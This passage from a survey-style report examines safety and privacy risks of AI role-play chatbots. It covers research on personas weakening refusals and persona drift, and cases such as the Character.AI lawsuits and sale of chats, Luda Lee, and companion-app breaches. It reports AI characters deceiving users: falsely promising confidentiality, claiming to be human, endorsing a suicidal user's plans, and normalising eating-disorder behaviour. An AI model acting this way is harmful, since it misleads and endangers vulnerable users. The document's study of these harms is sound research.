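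Interviews can give reasons that logs lack. A false name looks like a real one in a log, and only the user can explain that they chose it to hide from the company. The user who found painful events easier to approach through fiction was also saying that the fiction made the difference, and may well be right. But people don't always know why they said something, and they can't observe what they would have said without the character. Chiu and Foote also interviewed only active users, so their sample left out people who had revealed too much and quit.

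Comparing each person's chats in character with their chats out of character would remove some of these difficulties, because a lonely or talkative person would be compared only with themselves. Donated histories are long enough to make this possible. The comparison would still be weaker than random assignment, which You and colleagues used when some of their students spoke as a friend or relative, because people decide for themselves when to role-play. The woman from Whitby, for example, may choose to be an innkeeper only on evenings when she is already thinking about her brother.

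## Tests of how language models behave in character

Shuster and colleagues' second claim was that a harmful line from the chatbot offends less when one character says it to another, as when the thief threatens to steal money. They did not argue that a model produces fewer such lines in character, and in LIGHT they hardly needed to, because they had vetted the replies beforehand. The operator of a generative model can't do that, so it also matters whether playing a character makes harmful replies more or less common.

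### Harm inside and outside the story

Role-play can plausibly make a villain's threat to burn down a fictional inn less serious, but not a working recipe for poison or encouragement to self-harm, which can cause harm outside the story because the reader is real.

Wei, Zhang and Tyson (2026), in *Benchmarking and Understanding Safety Risks in AI Character Platforms*, tested 16 services, including Character.AI, where users talk to characters that other users have created. On each service, they divided 5,000 difficult questions among the 100 most popular characters, then divided the same questions among 100 randomly chosen characters. An automatic judge rated 65.1% of the answers unsafe on average, compared with 17.7% for ordinary language models.

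The questions covered 16 categories, from toxic language to fraud, and a villain's insult counted as much as a usable plan for fraud. Wei and colleagues made an exception for adult content from characters meant to produce it. They also acknowledge that unsafe content is not always bad in fiction, since a world of inoffensive characters would lack depth. The 65.1% therefore includes some content that is harmful only within the story, though it's unclear how much.

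The comparison also does not isolate the effect of having a character. Many of these services fine-tune their own models to stay in character and to talk with fewer restrictions, and the looser restrictions could explain much of the gap. But safety also varied between characters on the same service, along with their personality, occupation and relationship with the user. A classifier trained on such features identified the less safe characters with a score of 0.81 out of 1, which might be good enough to warn users before they start a chat.

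*Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (Juneja and Lomidze, 2026) looked more directly at harm outside the story. A language model played nine vulnerable users, such as people with depression or an eating disorder, and talked to Replika in its boyfriend or girlfriend mode. Of Replika's 1,674 replies, 15.2% were harmful. The rate reached 62.5% when users with an eating disorder talked about compensating for what they had eaten, and 56.2% when traumatised users talked about drugs or alcohol.

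Replika was playing a loving partner in these conversations. Its replies mostly expressed curiosity or care and almost never disapproval, so it often treated dangerous behaviour as normal. This is the yea-sayer effect that Dinan and colleagues described, and a character designed to be supportive may be especially prone to it. The scenarios were deliberately risky, so the 15.2% figure does not estimate the rate in everyday use. A smaller test on Character.AI showed the same pattern of agreeing emotionally with users without reservation.

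Harmful content in a story may also affect the user outside it. Parents and experts interviewed for *Principles of Safe AI Companions for Youth* (2025) worried that a character who describes a stabbing could make violence seem normal to a young user. The interviews don't establish that this happens, and it would be hard to confirm with the usual tests. *Identifying and Mitigating Bottlenecks in Role-Playing Agents* (2026) points out that judging one line at a time misses persuasive or normalising effects that build up over a long conversation.

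### Early tests with assigned personas

The first large test of models in character is now mainly of historical interest. *Toxicity in ChatGPT* (Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues, March 2023) tested GPT-3.5, the model then behind ChatGPT, with 90 personas, including historical figures, common names and simple descriptions such as "a good person". The researchers mostly asked for negative comments about subjects such as countries, religions and professions. Software scored each reply's toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers kept the highest score from five attempts.

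| Persona | Average toxicity | Chance of answering a toxic request |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 13% |
| A good person | 0.06 | 17% |
| A normal person | 0.14 | 38% |
| A bad person | 0.62 | 96% |
| Dictators | 0.40 | 86% |

A bad character made the model nearly six times as toxic, while a good one made it slightly less toxic than no character at all. The character "a normal person" barely changed the toxicity but almost tripled the chance that the model would answer, so even a character with no malice was enough to weaken its refusals.

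Readers may discount a dictator's opinion of a religion, but these insults still target a real religion and its followers outside the story. Some of the personas were also real people. The model produced insults in the voice of the boxer Muhammad Ali, which Deshpande and colleagues considered potentially defamatory. Using an invented persona, such as a blacksmith, avoids that problem.

People have misused role-play to weaken models' refusals, so an operator cannot assume that a request is harmless just because the user addresses it to a character.

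### One model fine-tuned as 95 characters

In *Beware of Your Po!*, Zhao, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured how training a model to play a character affects its refusals. The title refers to Po, the hero of *Kung Fu Panda*. In their example, a model adopted his playful tone while justifying something harmful.

Researchers tested LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that its developer had already trained to refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned a separate copy on each of 95 characters and sent each copy a standard set of 520 harmful requests. The average refusal rate fell from 98.46% to 74.78%, so failures to refuse rose from about one request in 65 to about one in four. The models' role-playing score, which compares their answers with reference answers, rose from 19.62 to 27.32.

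Refusal rates fell most for villain roles. They were 23.50% for Freddy Krueger, the killer in *A Nightmare on Elm Street*, and 44.70% for Gaston, the villain of *Beauty and the Beast*, compared with 88.90% for Stephen Hawking and 94.00% for Queen Catherine.

The requests were for real help with harmful acts, so this test concerns harm outside the story. But a reply that isn't a refusal may still be useless to a criminal. The model playing Krueger might have answered with a gleeful rant that contained no instructions, and a refusal rate would not distinguish that from a reply that gave them.

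Fine-tuning on entirely harmless text can also weaken refusals, so role-play may not explain all of the average fall. To find out, the researchers would have needed to fine-tune another copy of the model on a similar amount of ordinary conversation. The gap between Krueger and Hawking is better evidence that the character matters, because both models went through the same procedure.

### Holding the model near its original behaviour

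Zhao and colleagues' remedy looks for the training examples most likely to weaken refusals, and limits how much the model can change in response to them. It has four steps:

1. **Make two temporary versions of the original model.** This takes only written instructions and no training. A description of the character produces a "role" version. Adding unsafe instructions to the same description produces an "unsafe" version.
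2. **Score every training example.** An example consists of a prompt *x* and the character's reply *y*. Each version assigns the reply a probability π, which the researchers compare with the probability under the original model, π<sub>ref</sub>:

   s<sub>role</sub> = log [π<sub>role</sub>(y | x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x)]

   s<sub>unsafe</sub> = log [π<sub>unsafe</sub>(y | x) / π<sub>ref</sub>(y | x)]

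A score of zero means that the instructions made no difference, and a positive score means that they made the reply more likely. An example goes into the risky set if s<sub>unsafe</sub> is greater than s<sub>role</sub>. Both scores divide by the same π<sub>ref</sub>, so this happens when the unsafe version is more likely than the role version to give that reply. Training then uses all the examples, with a penalty on the risky ones, and minimises the combined loss L = L<sub>CE</sub> + λL<sub>KL</sub>.

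L<sub>CE</sub> is the cross-entropy loss, the usual one for fine-tuning. In its standard form it is the sum of −log p<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) over all the examples, where p<sub>θ</sub> is the model in training, so it falls as the character's replies become more likely. (The paper prints an extra p<sub>θ</sub> before the logarithm, presumably by mistake.)

The penalty, L<sub>KL</sub>, adds up p<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) log [p<sub>θ</sub>(y | x) / p<sub>ref</sub>(y | x)] over the risky examples only, where p<sub>ref</sub> is again the original model. This is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another. λ sets how much the penalty counts. The model can still learn from Gaston's nastier lines, but the penalty grows as its behaviour on them moves away from the original model's.

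The researchers tested the remedy on ten characters and three models. The table gives average refusal rates across three sets of harmful requests.

| Model | Original | After ordinary role-play fine-tuning | With the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3-8B | 95.06% | 72.97% | 87.08% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.31% | 81.31% | 91.98% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 98.10% | 91.44% | 95.15% |

The penalty restored between 56% and 82% of the refusals lost in role-play fine-tuning, and the models played their characters about as well as they did without the penalty. Gemma had lost far fewer refusals, so the damage from this fine-tuning depends heavily on the model.

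About 70% of the improvement came from having a penalty at all, regardless of which examples it was applied to. When Zhao and colleagues penalized randomly chosen examples instead of those selected as risky, LLaMA's refusal rate still rose from 72.97% to 82.86%. The selection also matched how dangerous each character was only roughly. It marked about 40% of the examples as risky for both Krueger and Gaston, although the model refused nearly twice as often when playing Gaston.

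They also compared their remedy with a method that leaves the fine-tuned model unchanged but alters how it chooses words as it replies. That method raised LLaMA's refusal rate to 94.48%, almost the original level, but lost more than half of the improvement in role-playing, which an operator with young users might well accept.

All three models are small and open, with at most 9 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. Zhao and colleagues did not settle whether refusals would fall as much in larger models. Many services also never fine-tune a model on a single character. Character.AI, for example, creates characters from written descriptions, according to *Beyond Her* (Deng, Xie and colleagues, 2026). Deng, Xie and colleagues also found in interviews that a character's personality was one of the things that shaped users' risk.

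### Drift in long conversations

The helpful assistant that answers most people's questions is a character that developers train models to play. A model can move away from that character to another during a conversation, without further training.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, measured this movement inside three open models. They recorded each model's activations (the numbers it computes as it produces each word) while it played 275 roles and while it acted as an assistant. They then subtracted the average for the roles from the average for the assistant to get a direction. A model's position along this direction shows roughly how much it resembles an assistant at a given moment.

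Researchers had other models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns with three language models. The three models stayed close to the assistant character when they helped with code or writing, but moved away from it when users talked about emotional problems or pressed them on whether AI is conscious.

In one of these conversations, Llama 3.3 70B was cautious at first with a lonely user, then claimed a special relationship with them. When the user spoke of leaving the world behind, the model endorsed the idea and missed the sign of a suicidal crisis. In another, Qwen 3 32B promised "I will be with you forever" to someone who was cutting off all human contact. Nobody had asked either model to play a companion. Companion services assign that role from the start, and their users often bring up the same emotional subjects.

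Across all the roles, distance from the assistant correlated moderately with harmful answers to the next question (0.39 to 0.52). But moving away from the assistant is not harmful in itself. A model playing an angel was about as far from the assistant as one playing a demon, but gave fewer harmful answers.

"Drift" may also be slightly misleading, because it suggests that the character wears away slowly. Lu and colleagues found that a model's position depended mainly on the user's latest message, and less on its earlier position. In one case, practical questions brought a model playing a criminal back towards the assistant. *ContextEcho* (2026) reports a similar pattern in very long coding sessions, where many of 23 models drifted but a single reminder largely restored the assistant's manner.

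Lu and colleagues also tested a way to limit the movement, which they call activation capping:

h ← h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h stands for the activations at one layer of the model, v for the assistant direction and ⟨h, v⟩ for the position along it. If the position falls below a threshold τ, the formula adds just enough of v to raise it to τ, and otherwise it leaves h unchanged. Capping several layers at once cut harmful answers by nearly 60% in a test with harmful personas and did not reduce the models' scores on four tests of ability. When the researchers replayed the conversations with the lonely users, the capped models encouraged contact with other people.

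With capping, the model still played the criminal but refused harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. This is encouraging for role-play services because it suggests that a model can play a character without adopting the character's willingness to do harm. But this was a single case, the users were simulated, and none of the three models was among the most capable of its time.

Models also drift from the fictional characters they are assigned. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) summarises earlier work in which models departed from their instructions within eight rounds of conversation. One explanation is that the instructions make up a shrinking share of the text the model works from. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) adds that the earlier work used LLaMA-2-70B talking to itself, so current models may stay in character for longer.

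*Prompting Against Persona Drift* suggests that a character written to be firm with users could become agreeable, because training rewards models for replies that people expect and approve of. This would be worse than a villain turning into a polite assistant halfway through a scene, which spoils the story but does little damage.

### Training a safe character into the model

If a model always plays some character, developers could try to give it a safe one that lasts. Pang, Hao and colleagues (2026) took this approach in *Beyond Refusal Patterns*, using a large model, Qwen3-Max, to create a fictional person who is honest, kind and polite, never offends anyone, and is good at everything from mathematics to art.

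Qwen3-Max then answered 609 questions from personality and values surveys as this person. To keep smaller models from learning only how to fill in surveys, the researchers had Qwen3-Max turn the questions into everyday situations. For example, the statement "I make friends easily" became a question about an invitation from a new neighbour. The researchers also added 240 harmful requests, which the character refused for its own reasons, such as respect for human dignity. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the answers without showing them the description of the character.

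For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned other copies on ordinary conversations and plain refusals of the same harmful requests. The table shows how often each version gave a harmful answer, averaged over five tests. The models marked "Instruct" had already been trained to follow instructions and to avoid harm.

| Model | Before | Ordinary safety training | Safe character |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma2-2B | 73.55% | 7.68% | 1.76% |
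| Llama3.1-8B | 65.84% | 15.31% | 8.69% |
| LRC-4B | 37.19% | 22.20% | 18.83% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 55.57% | 14.05% | 14.41% |
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | 24.08% | 20.59% | 21.94% |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 7.50% | 0.90% | 3.53% |

Each kind of training helped every model. Safe-character training did clearly better than ordinary training on Gemma and Llama, but slightly worse on one Qwen model and on both models that were already aligned. Public chatbots nearly always use already aligned models, so operators have little reason to expect much from safe-character training yet.

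The advantage on Gemma and Llama may come from the honesty and kindness that filled the safe character's answers, rather than from having a character. The ordinary conversations covered all sorts of topics. The researchers could test this by training a model on equally decent answers from hundreds of different people and seeing whether it does as well.

The method also suits fiction poorly, since a person who never offends anyone would be unconvincing as Gaston. A service could train the safe character first and then have it play Gaston. But if the service also fine-tuned the model on Gaston's lines, Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that the model would lose some of its safety.

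### Characters who repeat what they could not have heard

A reply can also do harm by revealing private information. Zhang (2026), in *The Curse of Knowledge in Role-Playing Language Models*, tested whether characters keep to what they could have learned in the story. In one scene, two mechanics talk in Spanish about where a mirror is hidden. A character standing nearby knows no Spanish, but when a companion asks about the conversation, the character says that the mirror is hidden in a warehouse.

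This happens because the software in such games records who is present, what everyone says and who can hear it, and sends the whole record to the model that speaks for the character. The model then has information that the character should not have.

Zhang wrote 480 scenes and gave each a twin that differed only in the hidden fact, such as which object was hidden and where. A model that merely guesses will name the twin's fact about as often as the true one. Subtracting the first rate from the second therefore shows how often the model used the hidden information. The 11 open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, used it in most kinds of scene. These are the figures for 96 scenes with invented characters:

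| What the character could not perceive | Use of the hidden fact, above guessing |
|---|---|
| Speech out of earshot | 74.7 points |
| Private messages to others | 72.0 points |
| Actions out of sight | 60.6 points |
| Speech in an unknown language | 35.6 points |

Most of the models answered correctly when Zhang asked them directly what the character could perceive, but they went beyond those limits when they spoke in character. Zhang suggests that they learned this from novels, which often describe what a character failed to notice.

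Most proprietary models did much better. In the tests of unheard and foreign speech, GPT-6 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Grok 4.7 never exceeded 9 points. Claude Sonnet 5.5 reached 26 points in one foreign-speech test, but its score fell to 3 when Zhang allowed it more reasoning.

However, good results could depend on details unrelated to secrecy. Gemma-4-31B went from 0 to 62 points when Zhang changed only the layout of the game's record. A combination of such changes raised Gemini 3.1 Pro from 0 to 21 points. An operator who tests a game and later reformats its data could therefore bring the leak back without noticing.

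The reliable solution was to keep the hidden information away from the model. Zhang had the software build a separate view for each character, which replaced a hidden event with whatever the character could still observe, such as somebody putting something away. The open-weight models' average fell from 60.7 points to zero, and they still used the facts their characters were allowed to know. Asking the model to do the filtering itself worked less well, and it often removed permitted information too, especially the contents of private messages the character was allowed to read.

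### Private messages in a shared game

Each conversation in LIGHT's public game had one player and one chatbot, so no other player could overhear it. Suppose the woman from Whitby plays her innkeeper in a game with several people. She sends a private message to a friend playing the priest, admitting that the quarrel over the mill is really about her own family's bakery. A third player asks the merchant, played by the model, what they are whispering about. If the software has sent the merchant's model the whole record, including the private message, the merchant may well tell him.

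The third player might take this for village gossip, even though the woman had stepped out of character to say it. Marking the message as private would not be enough. In Zhang's tests, labelling a message as one the character could not read lowered leakage by only 3.4 points compared with listing its recipients. The tests hid facts such as a glove in a sewer, so models might be more careful with a family quarrel. Zhang also did not test the proprietary models on private messages.

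A separate view for each character would protect the player's message to the priest if the software keeps track of who received what. It would not help if she had confided in the merchant, because he is supposed to remember what people tell him. Whether he repeats it to another player depends on how reliably the model keeps such information private, which these tests did not measure. The operator could give the merchant a separate memory for each player, but then he could never pass on rumours, which are a large part of what makes a village interesting.

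Players' profiles can also leak into a model's lines. In *Stranger, Fan, or Peer?*, Occhipinti, Nissim and Guerini (2026) had two copies of a small open model play film characters in conversation. When one copy could see the biography of the other's character, it used rare words from that biography more often. The share of dialogues containing such words rose from 2.17% to 3.09% with fine-tuned models, and from 28.62% to 31.61% without fine-tuning. In one dialogue, a writer from *The Third Man* began talking about remodelling and architects because his partner was an architect.

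The increases are small, but the measure counts only exact words and would miss a paraphrase. The biographies were also fictional, whereas users can put real details in a profile such as Character.AI's "User Persona". Occhipinti and colleagues advise designers to limit what each party's model can see of the others' profiles. The merchant's model, for example, needs the innkeeper's name and trade but not the home town her player entered.

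## What happened to users and their chats on commercial role-play services

Most tests of models in character used a program or a list of prepared questions in place of a real user. Commercial services have real users, and lawsuits, regulators and security researchers have made some of their experiences public. These cases can prove that something happens, and sometimes why, but not how common it is, because people don't sue over chats that went well. They also can't show what the same people would have told a chatbot that wasn't playing a character.

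Character.AI is the best-documented of these services. It had about 12 million monthly active users in 2026, who spent around two hours a day on it, according to a court filing described in *DOJ raises privacy concerns over potential sale of Character.AI chats* (Smalley, 2026).

### Two deaths

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida, died by suicide in February 2024 after months of conversations on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. She alleged that a manipulative chatbot had drawn him into a sexually exploitative relationship and reinforced his suicidal thoughts (Jones, 2026, *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*).

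Sewell was role-playing too. He talked mostly to a character based on Daenerys Targaryen, a queen in *Game of Thrones*, and called himself Daenero in the chats that the *New York Times* published after his death. The invented name hid his real one from anyone who saw only the text. Shuster and colleagues' argument depends on the character being a different person from the player, but the most important thing Daenero told the queen, that he thought about killing himself, was also true of Sewell.

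The published chats also show how a reply in character can go wrong. The queen pleaded with him not to hurt himself, but she did so as a lover who could not bear to lose him, and she didn't direct him to anyone who could help. According to the complaint, he later wrote that he could come home to her, and she urged him to do so, shortly before he died. Her reply would be tender in a love story, but it was dangerous if "home" meant death to him, and his earlier messages gave some reason to suspect that it did.

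Juliana Peralta, a 13-year-old from Colorado, died by suicide in November 2023. Her parents sued in September 2025. They alleged that she had repeatedly told a character called Hero, based on one in a video game, that she was thinking of suicide, and that the service kept the conversation going without getting her help. If that is right, a rule against sharing names and addresses would not have protected her, because her safety depended on somebody learning who she was.

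No court has decided whether the characters contributed to either death. In January 2026 Character.AI and Google, a co-defendant, agreed to settle several families' cases, including these two, and Jones reports that Garcia's was dismissed in October. Smalley counts at least seven families who have sued Character.AI over suicides or other harm to mental health. These lawsuits do not show how common harm is among the service's 12 million users, because many families would never sue and some of the teenagers might have come to harm anyway. Such cases can also arise without a fictional character. In August 2025 the parents of 16-year-old Adam Raine sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT.

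In November 2025 Character.AI stopped users under 18 from having open-ended conversations with its characters, a change it had announced the month before. Giella's *List of States Sounding Alarm on AI Company Selling Kids' Data* quotes the company calling these "extraordinary steps". The change removed the form of role-play that the lawsuits were about, at least for teenagers who gave their real age. But it was voluntary, and state officials warned that a new owner could reverse it, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Seeks Consumer Protections in Character.AI Bankruptcy* (2026).

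### Therapists who promise to keep a secret

Some characters published by Character.AI users present themselves as psychologists, therapists or doctors. Users brought them real troubles, including self-harm, eating disorders and suicidal thoughts, according to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026). Someone who wants advice about their own eating disorder has no reason to pretend to be someone else, so usually only the adviser in these conversations is fictional.

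Two consumer organisations, the US PIRG Education Fund and the Consumer Federation of America, tested a therapist character. When asked whether it would share what the user was telling it, the character replied that their privacy was its top priority and added, "Anything you share here stays just between you and me. That's a promise." State officials, and then the US Trustee, the Justice Department official who oversees bankruptcy cases, brought the exchange before a bankruptcy court in October 2026. Bot Mutiny's *DOJ Trustee Office Says Privacy Ombudsman Is Needed Over Possible Sale* (2026) reproduces the Trustee's filing in detail. The Trustee also quoted a reply in which the chatbot described itself as "a safe, confidential space" and said that it would share nothing without the user's permission.

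A character had no control over what happened to users' chats and information. Character.AI stored the chats, and Jones notes that the company's documentation describes training its models on users' interactions. Its privacy policy also let it disclose some user information in a sale of the business.

A fictional thief's threat offends less than a real one because nobody will carry it out. Nobody will keep a fictional therapist's promise of secrecy either, but that is a problem because the user's secret is real and the company already has it.

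Real therapists promise confidentiality, so a model that plays one convincingly tends to promise it too. An operator that trains its models to stay in character is therefore training them to mislead people about confidentiality. Character.AI's standing warning that "everything Characters say is made up" covers the promise if a user thinks to apply it. But someone who asks whether a chat is private is probably asking about the real service, and the model still answers in character.

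The filings don't show how many users asked the question or believed the answer. People found Zhan and colleagues' reciprocal chatbot less risky than the others that asked for personal details. It also promised confidentiality, but it is unclear how much the promises contributed to that impression.

In the same way, characters can mislead users about what they are. Garcia's complaint alleged that the service passed itself off as a real person and a licensed psychotherapist. A character who is human in the story will naturally claim to be human when asked. Mallory and other philosophers who see chatbots as fiction would point out that many users know the character isn't human and are playing along. That is probably true of most users, but it doesn't help someone who has begun to wonder whether the character is real.

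### What the company had on file

Character Technologies, the company behind Character.AI, filed for bankruptcy on 12 October 2026 and proposed to sell all or nearly all of its assets (*Chapter 11 Update and Transaction Notice*, 2026). Those assets included users' chats. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Asset Sale of Character.AI Amid Child Safety Concerns* (2026) reports more than 21 million US accounts, more than 2.1 million of them registered to minors.

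According to the Trustee, the company collected its users' names, email addresses, phone numbers, dates of birth, locations, interests, payment details, chats, photos and biographies. State attorneys general added that each chat was linked to the user's profile and IP address. The company's risk scores for users it had flagged were also for sale.

This is the metadata problem on a larger scale. No matter how carefully the woman from Whitby stayed in character, a service like this would have held her date of birth and payment details alongside the innkeeper's lines.

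A linked record can also harm people who disclosed nothing about themselves. If someone has spent a year playing a murderer, a new owner will find their real name beside messages that are enthusiastic about killing, and may not assume the messages were role-play. The risk scores could add to the problem, because if the company's system flagged a user for playing a suicidal character, the buyer would receive the score as a fact about the user.

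### Whether the company could sell the chats

In its privacy policy, Character.AI had told users that "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration". The version dated 1 July 2026 also stated that the company might "disclose certain information" to another company in a merger or a sale of assets. Bot Mutiny reports that the Trustee found this clause ambiguous, because it permitted disclosing personal information but did not mention selling it. The Trustee also pointed out that the company had revised its policy while apparently looking for a buyer. The company replied that the policy allowed the sale.

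Clauses of this kind are common, and a lawyer might well side with the company. But an ordinary user who had read the first sentence and then heard a therapist character promise secrecy could reasonably have concluded that the chats would not be passed to anyone else.

The Trustee asked for a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent expert who advises the court on how a sale would affect customers. On 30 October, Judge Brendan Shannon encouraged the company to consider one but did not require it, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The Trustee appointed Lucy Thomson to the role on 18 November.

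On 14 November, Character.AI chose Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC to make the opening bid for the platform. The bidder had been formed in Delaware the day before, as Hong (2026) reported in *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*. Its proposed agreement did not require it to keep the existing privacy protections and did not restrict how it could use the data or pass it on.

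Attorneys general from 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the sale, arguing that state law barred the sale of users' personal information, especially sensitive chats and chats users had written as minors. They complained that the buyer could resell the data without telling anyone, and that Character.AI had told bidders, but not the court or its users, about its safety failures. Duncan (2026) notes in *AG Rayfield Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character AI Users’ Private Chats* that the buyer would also have had no duty to delete a user's data on request.

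Character.AI first asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer confidential, then identified it as Octave Advisors, a New York investment firm. The judge approved Smirks and Pangs as lead bidder on 24 November, according to Constantin (2026) in *Character.AI ‘promised users they would never sell’ data, AGs say*. The judge's approval settled who would open the auction but did not authorize a sale.

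### The December auction

Smirks and Pangs won the auction on 1 December, and Character.AI gave the terms the next day in *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026). The bid was much higher than in November, and the company now excluded some of the data from the sale.

| | Opening bid, November | Winning bid, December |
|---|---|---|
| Price | $10 million in cash, plus some of the company's debts | More than $32 million in cash and other consideration |
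| Chats of adult users | Included | Included |
| Accounts of under-18 users | Included | Excluded |
| Privacy after the sale | No limits on the buyer in the agreement | Company describes the buyer as "committed" to its existing standards |

The winning bid included $24.7 million in cash, according to The News International's *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business for $24.7M cash in bankruptcy auction* (2026). That is a little over a dollar for each of the 21 million US accounts, though the buyer also gets the app, the brand and the AI models. Disney won a separate lot, mainly a licence to some of the company's intellectual property, for $20 million. The Trustee had noted in October that Disney's bid did not appear to involve personal information.

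As of 5 December, the court had not ruled on either sale. It is due to hear them on 7 and 8 December, and the company expects to complete both at the end of the month if the judge approves them.

Character.AI denies that it is selling data to a data buyer. It argues that the chats have to move with the platform so that users can keep their accounts, characters and conversations. This argument has some force, because some of Chiu and Foote's interviewees were very afraid of losing their conversations. Deleting every chat would protect those users from the new owner but also take away something they care about.

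But the buyer only needs to store the chats to keep the service running. The attorneys general objected to the buyer also being free to resell them or use them for something else. A stated commitment to high standards doesn't bind a buyer the way a contract term would. Sydney Saubestre, a privacy analyst whom Smalley quotes, suggests that customers should at least have to opt in before their data is transferred. People who want to keep a companion could then do so, and the chats of those who had forgotten about their account would stay out of the sale.

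#### What excluding minors leaves in

The company's exclusion covers the accounts of users under 18 and the data associated with them. This is a significant concession, since the November agreement would have included about 2.1 million such accounts, but the states had asked for more. They wanted to protect chats that people had written as minors. The company's wording refers to the user's age and doesn't mention their age when they wrote, so it may not protect someone who confided in a character at 15 and is now 19. The exclusion also depends on users having given their true age, which many children have a reason not to do.

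The sale also includes the AI models, which the company trained partly on users' conversations. Kentucky's attorney general has accused it of "retroactively repurposing user data" for this training, as reported in *Kentucky Attorney General Files Lawsuit Against Character AI*, and of concealing how it used children's data. The company has not been found liable. Excluding minors' chats from the sale would not undo the training, and Jones warns that outsiders can sometimes recover personal details from a model's training data. The states also asked the judge to exclude models trained on certain sensitive data, citing earlier cases in which US regulators had ordered companies to destroy such models.

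It is hard to tell how much this matters to any one teenager. A model learns from so many messages that it rarely repeats a particular one, so the stored chat is a much greater threat to the person who wrote it than the trained model is. But according to the states, Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from, so someone could check what each model was trained on.

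### Luda Lee, who spoke in other people's messages

The chatbot Luda Lee caused a different kind of harm because it disclosed private messages in its replies. Scatter Lab, a South Korean company, released it in December 2020 with the persona of a cheerful 20-year-old student. The company withdrew the chatbot within about three weeks, after complaints about hateful remarks and replies that seemed to contain real people's names and addresses.

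South Korea's Personal Information Protection Commission investigated Scatter Lab and published its findings in April 2021. Besides Luda, the company ran apps that analysed people's relationships, to which users had uploaded their conversations from KakaoTalk, the country's main messaging service. Scatter Lab had used about 9.4 billion of these messages, from around 600,000 people, to develop Luda. It had not removed or encrypted the names, phone numbers and addresses in them before training. The commission concluded that users seeking relationship advice had not validly agreed to this use of their messages, and fined the company.

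Luda was a retrieval model, like the chatbots in LIGHT, but it chose its replies from about 100 million messages written by women in their twenties. Reading them all before release, at one second each, would have taken more than three years without a break.

Vetting for offensive language would not have solved the problem, because a polite reply such as "I'll wait for you outside the bank in Mapo" can still reveal personal information. A similar risk would exist in LIGHT if the researchers had added players' messages to the chatbot's possible replies, although those players knew they were talking to a research project. The women whose words Luda used had been writing to their boyfriends and friends, many of whom had never used Scatter Lab's apps.

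Shuster and colleagues' argument concerns what players reveal during the game, so it doesn't apply to people who never played. Giving Luda a fictional name and age may even have made the leak harder to notice, because a user who saw her mention an address would at first assume it was part of the character.

The commission found that Scatter Lab had also published 1,431 sentences from the messages on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and that these included 22 first names and 34 place names. The company had meant to remove personal details before publishing the sentences.

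### AI Dungeon and its private stories

AI Dungeon, a text adventure from the American company Latitude, is the commercial service most similar to LIGHT. The player writes what a hero does, often in a fantasy world, and the model writes what happens next. Players could publish their stories, but many kept them private.

In April 2021 OpenAI, whose GPT-3 model powered the game, found that some players were generating sexual stories about children and told Latitude to act. Latitude introduced an automatic filter and told players that its staff might read private stories it flagged. Many players were furious, partly because the filter was crude. Tom Simonite reported in *Wired* that a mention of an "8-year-old laptop" could trigger it.

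No outsider had broken in, and Latitude had a serious reason to look. But the case shows a conflict between the two aims that role-play is supposed to serve, protecting personal information and preventing harmful content, because somebody or something has to read a private story to find harmful content in it. The more an operator relies on human reviewers to correct a filter's mistakes, the more players who did nothing wrong have their stories read by strangers. This was less of a problem in LIGHT, because players had agreed from the start that researchers would read and publish their messages.

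The affair also suggests that private matters can enter even a remote, imaginary world. A security researcher found a flaw that gave access to players' adventures and analysed a large sample of them. About a third were sexually explicit. A story about elves may not contain a postcode, but a player may be just as anxious to keep it from an employer. Neither the researcher nor Latitude's staff could have told from reading the stories whether they reflected the players' real desires.

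### Leaks from companion apps

Character.AI's users may at least learn who is getting their chats. People whose chats leak usually don't.

In October 2024, 404 Media reported that a hacker had taken data from Muah.AI, a service for creating sexual companions. Have I Been Pwned, a site where people can check whether their details have appeared in a breach, counted 1.9 million email addresses in the data, many containing the user's real name. The data also included the prompts that users had written to create their companions, some of which described the sexual abuse of children.

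A prompt describing an imaginary girlfriend identifies nobody by itself, but next to a work email address it could end a marriage or a career. The users had also written these descriptions as instructions to the service, before any role-play began, so they had no character to attribute the wish to, unlike someone who confesses through an innkeeper.

In 2025, researchers at Cybernews found that the developer of two companion apps, Chattee Chat and GiMe Chat, had left a server open to anyone who knew where to find it. The server exposed about 43 million messages from some 400,000 users, an average of just over 100 each, and more than 600,000 images and videos. The data contained no names or email addresses, but it included IP addresses and codes that identified users' devices.

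These users were better protected than Muah.AI's, because a stranger could not search for a colleague's name. They had this protection because the server happened not to send the information needed for such a search, not because they were role-playing. An attacker could still match a device code or an IP address with records from another breach. Some users had also sent photos, and a photo of a user's own face shows who they are, whatever name they use in the story.

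## Safeguards and legal rules for public role-play chatbots

Users can do little about a leak or sale of their chats once a company has stored them, so some safeguards act while the user is still writing. Others limit how long the company keeps the chat or what the character can bring up again. A third group deals with what the character says.

### Warnings before a message is sent

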